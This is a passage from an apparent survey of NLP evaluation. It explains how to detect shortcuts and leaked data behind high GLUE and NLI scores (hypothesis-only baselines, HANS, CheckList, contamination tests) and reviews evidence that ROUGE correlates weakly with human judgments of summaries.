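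They also trained models on up to 8.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). GLUE scores stopped improving after 1 to 2 trillion, even though the models kept getting better at predicting hidden words. Results on SQuAD and a search benchmark levelled off too, so GLUE's ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation.

GLUE can also show how much ability a model keeps after compression. Park and colleagues made the UltraBERT encoders, with 380 million and 150 million parameters, by removing parts of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and training the smaller versions to imitate a stronger one. UltraBERT's best GLUE score is 91.0, while the rival Ettin encoders score 88.9 and 90.8 at comparable sizes. The 1.9-point difference between the two Ettin models is large enough to be informative, but UltraBERT's 0.2-point lead over the larger one could easily be luck.

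GLUE scores may also have room to rise for models that learn from very little text and for fine-tuning methods that change only a few of a model's weights. Here the aim is to measure how much a restriction lowers performance, and GLUE scores can drop a lot, as they did when BERT had only 500 examples per task.

Park and colleagues leave WNLI out of their averages. That omission alone would lower the human score from 87.1 to 85.9 and Vega v1's from 91.3 to 90.4.

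## How to check whether a high GLUE score comes from shortcuts or leaked data

A system can answer a GLUE item correctly by understanding the sentences, using a shortcut, or recalling the answer from its training data. The score is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers hide part of the input, build items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, make small changes to ordinary items, and look for signs that a model has memorised the data. Hiding part of the input is a good first check because it needs only the existing data and a simple classifier.

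### Hide part of the input

In NLI, the right label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do no better than always giving the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this on MNLI and on SNLI, an older collection of about 570,000 pairs whose premises are photo captions. Their classifier was fastText, a simple program that looks only at which words and word pairs a text contains:

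| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The clues came from how people wrote the data. Each crowdworker received a premise and had to write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. People doing this quickly tend to reuse the same tricks. For a contradiction, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose or a cause. For example, one worker wrote that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it "to help provide for her family". For an entailment, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", or deleted words from the premise, which made these hypotheses shorter.

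Gururangan and colleagues called such traces annotation artifacts. Some may have come from the instructions given to workers. SNLI's guidelines paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a particular model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test items into those that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 87.6 on MNLI's easy matched items and 64.1 on the hard ones.

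Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, ran a similar test on pre-trained models, using phrases that strongly predict a label. For instance, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They counted an item as easy if all such phrases in it pointed to the right label, and as hard if all of them pointed to a wrong one. On MNLI, they found:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
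|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent (not pre-trained) | 92.7 | 54.4 | 38.3 |
| BERT | 95.2 | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| XLNet | 96.3 | 78.2 | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa | 96.5 | 81.4 | 15.1 |

RoBERTa still scores 15 points lower on the hard items, where the phrases mislead, than on the easy ones. But it beats InferSent by 27 points on the hard items and only 4 on the easy ones, so better use of these phrases can't explain most of the progress on MNLI.

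The same test can also show that a dataset lacks this kind of shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and MNLI, and these scored 32.7% and 36.4% on GLUE's diagnostic set, close to chance.

### The flaw in the first release of QNLI

Hiding part of each item won't reveal a shortcut that depends on comparing items. The first release of QNLI had such a shortcut. One of each question's candidate sentences was right, so a system could pick the best one.

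Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MT-DNN, treated QNLI as a ranking task of this kind. Wang and colleagues later replaced the dataset. The development scores on both releases show how much the flaw was worth:

| Model | First release | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| MT-DNN | 97.4 | 92.9 |

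MT-DNN's lead fell from 6.9 points to 0.5. A version of MT-DNN without multi-task training had scored 96.1 on the first release, so ranking probably accounted for most of the original lead.

The practice continued after the correction. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) describes a later MT-DNN entry that merged the answers of a ranking model trained on the first release and a classifier trained on the second. It scored 96.0 on the test set, while the same model scored 93.2 on the corrected release's development set. Anyone comparing QNLI scores should check that both systems judged each pair on its own.

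### Build cases where the shortcut fails

If a model relies on a known shortcut, it should fail on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) on this principle. They suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and tested three versions of this rule:

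| Heuristic | The model assumes entailment if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

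MNLI's training set favors these rules. It has 2,158 examples that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" is paired with "I care". A model can get these right with another shortcut, by treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

McCoy and colleagues generated the HANS sentences from templates. In one template, the premise is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]" and the hypothesis is the second noun followed by the verb. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 examples per template, HANS has 30,000 items. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in any order, so a model can't succeed just by knowing that books don't read students. They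 also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

They fine-tuned the smaller BERT model on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was:

| Heuristic | Heuristic gives the right answer | Heuristic gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

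Three older models without pre-training scored between 1% and 11% when the heuristic was wrong. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in the premise "The senators mentioned the artist" and the hypothesis "The artist mentioned the senators".

Some HANS sentences are hard for people too, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager". Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

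BERT's scores on HANS are strong evidence of a bias towards "entailment", but HANS alone can't fully identify the cause, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from the premise. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple pair of sentences, whether or not they shared words, would get the same scores.

### Is the model or the data at fault?

McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT could do better by adding 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in every category, and its MNLI score stayed about the same (84.4%, compared with 84.1%).

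BERT might simply have memorised the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some types of sentence left out of training. The results were mixed:

| Type of sentence left out of training | Accuracy with MNLI only | Accuracy with other HANS-like examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause on the subject, not entailed | 1% | 93% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said", not entailed | 22% | 98% |
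| Clause after a verb such as "remembered", entailed | 99% | 43% |
| Passive, entailed | 100% | 0% |

The passive result shows how one shortcut can replace another. The added examples included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, but none that did, and BERT apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed".

The extra training also helped on a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

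One reason to blame the data is that BERT learned the right answers once it had suitable examples. Earlier research also found that BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which suggests that it could tell subjects from objects before it saw any NLI data. But the model may also be to blame, because SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure as input, did better than two other older models on the subsequence and constituent cases after training on the same MNLI data. The data therefore contained some evidence against the heuristics, but the other two models failed to use it.

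McCoy and colleagues attribute the problem mostly to the data, and the training experiment supports them. Adding counterexamples can work, but they need to include both labels for each type of sentence.

### Perturb the inputs

HANS tests only shortcuts that its designers thought of. A broader approach is to make small changes to ordinary inputs and see whether the model's answers change as they should.

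Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general method in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a tool called CheckList. A developer lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo.
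- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer a certain way. Adding "I hate it" to a review, for example, should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

On QQP, where a model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate. Yet both failed 78% of the CheckList items in which one question added a modifier that changed the meaning, such as "accredited" before "photographer". Swapping two neighbouring letters changed BERT's answer on 18% of pairs and RoBERTa's on 12%. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

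Adversarial GLUE, which Boxin Wang and colleagues released in 2021, applies attacks to five GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE). The attacks include typos, synonyms and distracting additions, chosen to make models fail. The larger versions of three models had these average scores:

| Model | Original items | Adversarial GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
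| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

An attack is a fair test only if the right answer stays the same. Boxin Wang and colleagues had people check the automatically generated items and found that around 90% had changed the meaning or misled the human readers too, so robustness scores based on unchecked attacks may be far too low. Even the checked items were selected for difficulty, so BERT's score of 33.7 does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary text with a few typos.

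### Look for leaked data

Anyone can download GLUE's training and development sets with their labels, so the web text used to train a language model may include them. Among the test sets, only those for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI have private labels.

A large model's high score on GLUE's development sets may reflect ability, memory of the examples, or both. A low score is easier to interpret, because the model did poorly even if it had seen the examples in training. A score from GLUE's website on one of the four tasks with private test labels is better evidence of ability than any development score, although the test sentences are public.

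Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested whether models could recite benchmark data. For an NLI item, they gave the model the name of the dataset, the part the item came from, the first sentence and the label, and asked for the second sentence exactly as it appears in the dataset. As a control, they made a similar request without naming the dataset. If the model's output is significantly closer to the original when the dataset is named, the model has probably seen the data. They measured closeness partly with ROUGE-L, which suits this test because the aim is to detect copied wording.

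In a second version of the method, GPT-4 judges whether the output is an exact or near-exact match. The best version agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases across seven datasets, including RTE and WNLI. The study concluded that GPT-4 had seen WNLI and two datasets outside GLUE.

If a model recites a distinctive sentence from the benchmark, that is good evidence it was exposed to the sentence. But a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it, so a failure to recite is only weak evidence that there was no exposure. Recitation also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. To estimate that, a developer would need to compare the model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on new items of the same kind and difficulty.

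Asking a model whether it has seen a dataset is much less reliable. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, report that Google's chatbot Bard said it had seen datasets like HANS, while the GPT models did not say they had seen the data used in the study. Neither answer is proof, because models often make false statements about their training.

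### Large language models on HANS

Mueller and colleagues also tested ten large language models on HANS without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained eight examples from MNLI, followed by a HANS item. In a second condition, the examples also showed step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). There were 300 items for each label, so the margin of error on most scores is around ±5 points. Results for six of the models, in percent, were:

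| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed, with reasoning | Not entailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

Most of the ten models did much better than the fine-tuned BERT on the "not entailed" items, but were still biased towards answering "entailment". Reasoning lowered accuracy on the "not entailed" items for eight of the ten. It usually raised accuracy on the entailed items, so a developer who looked only at those would have concluded that reasoning usually helped.

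These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform. HANS has been public since 2019, so a newer model's training data may include its items or templates. Sentences from new templates would be a better test.

The table also shows why a low score on HANS doesn't always indicate a shortcut. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8% and 9%. A model that followed the heuristics would get nearly all the entailed items right, so something else must have gone wrong, perhaps with the format of its answers. GPT-3 without reasoning had the opposite bias from the one HANS was designed to detect. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily distinguish poor handling of grammar from a preference for superficial cues or trouble learning a task from a prompt. At a minimum, a developer should report scores for the two labels separately and check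 that the model can do the task on ordinary items in the same format.

### NLI data written by language models

Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't remove annotation artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT to predict the label from the hypothesis alone:

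| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

GPT-4 was the most repetitive in one respect, using the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses also labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, so GPT-4's artifacts resembled the human ones.

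The labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. Checking labels by hand would therefore have missed the problem, so anyone generating such data should also run a hypothesis-only test. The study used 2023 models and did not filter their output, so newer models or more varied prompts might do better.

### Can training remove shortcuts?

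Deleting the training examples that contain artifacts can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Deletion also discards useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

In *HypoNLI*, filtering out about a third of the SNLI training data raised the accuracy of ESIM, a model without pre-training, from 68.2% to 70.9% on hard items but lowered its overall accuracy from 87.6% to 86.2%. Removing the same number of examples at random did not improve accuracy on the hard items. The strictest filter left only 4% of the data, and overall accuracy fell to 65.3%.

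Other methods keep the data and change the training. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) added a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the model's representation of the hypothesis. Training adjusts the representation to make that prediction harder. A model trained on SNLI in this way beat the ordinary version on 9 of 12 other test sets. Most of the gains were under 2 points, and Belinkov and colleagues tuned the settings separately on each test set's development data. Accuracy also fell by 1.75 points on SNLI's hard subset, where a method that removes artifacts ought to help.

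Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model answers confidently. Before rescaling, each example's weight is approximately:

weight = 1 / confidence^1.5

On SNLI, accuracy was almost unchanged (89.1%, versus 89.3% with standard training). The main model's predictions matched the hypothesis-only model's on 45.0% of items, down from 49.85%.

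This is weak evidence because the reported numbers conflict. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The main model is wrong on only 10.9% of items, so if the 57.7% figure were right, the two models would have to agree on at least 46.8% of items, but the reported agreement is lower. The 45.8% figure is possible, but it is far below the 67.0% that fastText reached on SNLI in 2018, so the hypothesis-only model probably missed many of the artifacts. The example weights don't match the formula either. Confidences of 0.38 and 0.91 should give weights that differ by a factor of 3.7, but the reported weights differ by a factor of ten.

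Even if the numbers were consistent, lower agreement would not show that the method works, because a model can agree less with a hypothesis-only classifier by making different mistakes. Accuracy on hard items or on HANS would be a more direct test.

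## How well ROUGE agrees with human judges

GLUE answers are right or wrong, but ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, which matters only if summaries with more overlap are also better. Researchers check this by comparing ROUGE scores with human ratings. The first large check, in 2004, found excellent agreement on some tasks. Later checks on newer systems found much weaker agreement, and for score differences of the size that papers usually report, the best available estimate of agreement is close to zero.

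### How researchers validate a metric

To validate the metric, researchers collect summaries of the same documents from several systems. People rate the summaries, and the researchers correlate those ratings with the metric's scores.

For a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's human ratings and metric scores over all the documents and then correlate the averages. This measures how well the metric ranks systems. For a summary-level correlation, they correlate the ratings and scores across systems for each document separately and then average the correlations. This measures how well the metric ranks different summaries of the same document.

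Many recent studies use Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of systems. If the metric and the human judges put P pairs in the same order and Q pairs in the opposite order, then, ignoring ties:

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

A τ of 1 means that ROUGE and the human judges put every pair in the same order, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half the pairs, as they would by chance. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs.

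Suppose people give system A's summaries 2 points out of 5, B's 3 and C's 4 on each of three articles. The ROUGE-1 scores are:

| | A | B | C | τ with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Article 2 | 35 | 40 | 30 | −0.33 |
| Article 3 | 40 | 30 | 35 | −0.33 |
| **Average** | 31.7 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 1.00 |

The average ROUGE scores rank the systems in the same order as the human ratings, so the system-level correlation is 1. The summary-level correlation, the mean of the three article values, is only 0.11. On article 3, the summary that people like least has the highest ROUGE score.

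Averaging over many documents cancels much of a metric's error, so a metric can be useful for comparing systems even if it is unreliable on single summaries. A developer who wants to filter out bad summaries needs a metric that correlates well with human judgments of individual summaries.

### Lin's validation on the DUC data

Lin compared ROUGE with the coverage scores that DUC's assessors had given from 2001 to 2003. These are some of the system-level Pearson correlations, using all the available references and no stemming or stopword removal:

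| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
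| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

ROUGE correlated very well with human judgments of single-article summaries but less well with judgments of multi-article summaries, where Lin described achieving high correlation as an open problem. He suspected that assessors had judged too few summaries for the human scores to be stable. With 14 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so ROUGE-1's result for 2001 is borderline.

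ROUGE's agreement with human judges also depended on its settings. Removing stopwords raised ROUGE-1's correlation on the 2001 multi-article task from 0.53 to 0.87, but leaving them in later became standard practice.

Several features of DUC made these tests easier for ROUGE than its later uses. The coverage scores measured how much of one reference summary's content a system's summary covered, which is close to what ROUGE estimates. Summaries also had a fixed length, and most systems copied whole sentences from news articles. Copied sentences are usually grammatical and rarely misstate the article, so systems differed mainly in the content they chose.

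DUC's systems probably also differed widely in quality, as systems in shared evaluations usually do. A Pearson correlation can be high simply because one or two very weak systems score badly both on the metric and with the judges.

Adding reference summaries modestly improved ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgments. On the 2001 single-article task, the correlation rose from 0.84 with one reference to 0.87 with three. The gain was larger on the 2003 multi-article task, from 0.69 with one reference to 0.79 with four.

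### Neural systems on CNN / Daily Mail

By 2019, researchers were using ROUGE on abstractive systems, with one reference per article and no length limit. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, tested it under these conditions. They took 100 CNN / Daily Mail articles and the output of 13 systems, and had five people rate each summary on four qualities:

- relevance, whether it selects the important content
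- consistency, whether its facts match the article
- fluency, the quality of its individual sentences
- coherence, how well the sentences fit together

With the original reference, ROUGE scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.03 to 0.08 with human ratings. Kryściński and colleagues suspected that noise in the individual scores was hiding a relationship, so they also compared the rankings of the systems. Kendall's τ was still weak, at 0.27 to 0.31, though it rose to between 0.42 and 0.49 for extractive systems alone. They also collected extra references, up to ten per article, but these did not improve the correlations and often lowered them.

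They then checked 200 summaries from abstractive systems for factual errors and found them in 60, or 30%. One article described how a teacher tackled a student who had opened fire at a school, but the summary said that the teacher had opened fire. ROUGE compares a summary with the reference and never with the article, so it cannot directly detect such an error.

The near-zero correlations may partly reflect poor human ratings. The raters were ordinary English speakers, and a larger study the next year found that such ratings can be unreliable.

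### SummEval, one quality at a time

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had both crowdworkers and experts rate 16 neural systems' summaries of 100 CNN / Daily Mail articles on the same four qualities. The three experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation. After a first round, they reconsidered the ratings they disagreed on most, and their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

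The crowdworkers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. One summary repeated itself and included the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

Fabbri and colleagues therefore used only the experts' ratings to validate the metrics. With 11 references per article, the system-level τ was:

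| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

ROUGE-1's 0.41 for relevance means that it ranked about 71% of system pairs in the same order as the experts did. ROUGE-L, which most papers report, did worse than ROUGE-1 on every quality, and on consistency it did worse than summary length alone.

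ROUGE-2's τ of 0.59 with consistency is surprising, since ROUGE can't check facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that copying explains it. Systems that copied long passages from the article made few factual errors, and such passages also tend to match the references' word sequences. A measure of copying alone had a τ of 0.65 with consistency. ROUGE's correlation may therefore come from what would be called a shortcut in GLUE, and it could disappear for systems that write in their own words.

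Individual systems show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Bottom-Up is an abstractive system from 2018:

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 41.2 | 38.2 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |
| Lead-3 | 39.9 | 36.1 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Original reference | | | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |

Bottom-Up beat Lead-3 by 1.3 points on ROUGE-1 and 2.1 on ROUGE-L, which would have counted as clear progress in a paper, but the experts preferred Lead-3 on all four qualities.

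### Do metrics fail on good summaries or on similar ones?

One explanation for these results is that researchers validated ROUGE on weak summaries and then used it on strong ones. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that most human ratings came from the shared evaluations of 2008 and 2009, whose best systems later became baselines.

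No human ratings existed for better summaries, so Peyrard compared metrics with each other. He used a search algorithm to assemble about 160,000 extractive summaries, from random ones to the highest-scoring ones it could find for each metric. He selected those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had a τ of 0.71 with each other over the whole collection, but −0.19 among the selected summaries.

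If two metrics rank good summaries in opposite orders, at least one of them must disagree with human judges. Peyrard had no human ratings, so he could not tell which. He cited a 2013 study by Rankel and colleagues, which used human ratings of older systems and found that ROUGE agreed less with the judges when only the best systems were compared.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, offered a different explanation. They divided each document's summaries into thirds by average score and calculated the agreement within each third. Between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, they found:

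| Summaries compared | 2008–2009 data | CNN / Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Lowest third | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Middle third | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Highest third | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The agreement fell in each third of the summaries, but least among the best ones. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that the metrics disagree whenever summaries have similar scores, because such summaries are hard to rank.

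Peyrard had anticipated this objection. His high-scoring range covered 38% of the full range, about as much as the human-rated summaries did (35%), yet the metrics agreed well on the human-rated summaries. But his selection rule may have lowered the correlations, because it excluded summaries that scored badly on every metric and kept those that scored well on one metric and badly on another. Bhandari and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem, so their explanation seems more likely, at least for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

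Difficulty scoring similar summaries is at least as serious for a developer as difficulty scoring good ones, because a new system is usually only slightly better or worse than the last.

### The differences that papers report

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, used human ratings to test ROUGE on this kind of comparison. They surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN / Daily Mail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, which is also the average gap between the top five models in Grusky's comparison. They asked how often people agree with ROUGE when two systems are that close.

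They used two collections of human ratings, each covering 100 CNN / Daily Mail articles. The first was SummEval's relevance ratings for 16 systems. The second was REALSumm's ratings for 25 systems, which measure how much of the reference's content a summary includes.

Earlier studies had calculated each system's average ROUGE score on only the 100 articles with human ratings, although papers report averages over the full test set of 11,490. Deutsch and colleagues' first change was to use the full test set, which reduced the variance of the average ROUGE scores by about 99%. The human averages still came from the 100 rated articles.

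Their second change was to calculate τ from only those pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than a chosen amount:

| Pairs of systems | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs up to 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Across all pairs, ROUGE-1 agreed with the human ratings about 73% of the time on SummEval and 87% on REALSumm. For the close pairs, it agreed 54% and 50% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

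The same metric can look good over all pairs because most of those pairs are easy. Imagine five weak systems and five strong ones, which make 45 pairs. In 25 of them, one system is weak and the other is strong. In the remaining 20, both systems come from the same group. Suppose a metric always recognises the strong group but can only guess within a group. It orders all 25 mixed pairs correctly and about 10 of the other 20, so:

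τ = (35 − 10) / 45 = 0.56

The metric can't identify the best of the strong systems, even though this looks like a respectable validation result. REALSumm's systems resemble this example because their ROUGE scores form low, middle and high clusters about 5 points apart, with one outlier.

With 11,490 test articles, a paired bootstrap can often show that a ROUGE lead of 0.5 points is not due to the choice of articles. This is evidence that the new system's summaries share more words with the references, but not that people would find the summaries better.

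The estimate of zero correlation is uncertain because it rests on only about 24 pairs, the roughly 20% of SummEval's 120 pairs whose scores were within 0.5 points of each other. Even if those pairs were independent, an agreement of 54% would have a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, so the data can't rule out a moderate correlation.

The human ratings are also noisy. Deutsch and colleagues estimated that if people rated the same systems on a fresh sample of 100 articles, the old and new rankings would have a τ of only 0.80 to 0.85. The ratings are probably least stable for systems of similar quality, and this instability would lower the correlation of even a perfect metric.

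But noisy ratings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. On SummEval, BERTScore, a newer metric that compares words by their meaning in context, had a τ of 0.77 over all pairs and still had 0.42 over the 20% of pairs it scored closest together. These may not be the same pairs that ROUGE scored closest, so the comparison with ROUGE is rough. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw a definite conclusion and call for people to compare similar systems directly. So far, nobody has good evidence that a gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points means better summaries.

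### Medical reviews

Most of this evidence comes from news articles. Cohan and Goharian (2016) concluded in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* that ROUGE was not very reliable for scientific articles. In medicine, a summary can score high on ROUGE and still get the basic facts of the research wrong.

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) studied six systems that wrote an overall conclusion from the abstracts of several medical studies. The reference summaries were the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question.

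Two annotators with biomedical training checked whether each summary agreed with the reference on the patients, the treatment and the outcome. Separately, five raters saw pairs of summaries and chose the one that better reflected the reference. The resulting ranks were:

| System | ROUGE | Agreement on patients, treatment and outcome | Raters' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
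| SciSpace | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 3 | 5 |

By ROUGE score, SciSpace was second and ITTC-1 fifth, but SciSpace came last and ITTC-1 first with both the annotators and the raters. The Spearman correlation of the ROUGE ranking is −0.66 with the annotators' ranking and 0.03 with the raters' preferences.

With only six systems, a correlation of −0.66 could be due to chance, so the study doesn't prove that ROUGE generally gives worse medical summaries higher scores. But the judges were rating how similar each summary's content was to the reference, which undermines the defence that people disagree with ROUGE because they are judging something else.

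Stock phrases may be part of the problem. The systems repeated long word sequences from their training summaries, and some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's output. One common phrase was "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". Such a phrase can match many words of a reference even when the summary names the wrong treatment or reverses the conclusion.

*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports that several newer metrics designed to measure factual accuracy correlated only weakly with human judgments.

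### When the summaries are better than the references

ROUGE gives its highest score to a summary that matches the reference. But in the SummEval ratings above, the original CNN / Daily Mail references scored lower than Lead-3 on every quality. Pre-trained systems did better still. BART, for example, got 4.18 for coherence and 4.25 for relevance, compared with 3.26 and 3.77 for the references.

Much of this is explained by how the references were made. They are bullet points joined together, so they often don't read as continuous text, and some contain advertising for other pages. One reference about a footballer ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news", and a system that correctly leaves this out loses recall. Kryściński and colleagues used simple search patterns to find flaws of this kind in about 4% of the test set. The experts' low ratings suggest that milder problems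 are more common.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, given only a description of the task, with models fine-tuned on summarisation datasets. People overwhelmingly preferred GPT-3's summaries, and *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023) notes that they often did so even when automatic metrics favoured another system. Goyal and colleagues concluded that automatic metrics, including those that don't use reference summaries, could not reliably evaluate GPT-3.

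A fine-tuned model has an advantage on ROUGE that has little to do with quality. It was trained on thousands of references from the same dataset, so it can match their length, style and typical choice of facts. A model given only an instruction has no such examples to follow, so its summaries are less likely to resemble Daily Mail bullet points.

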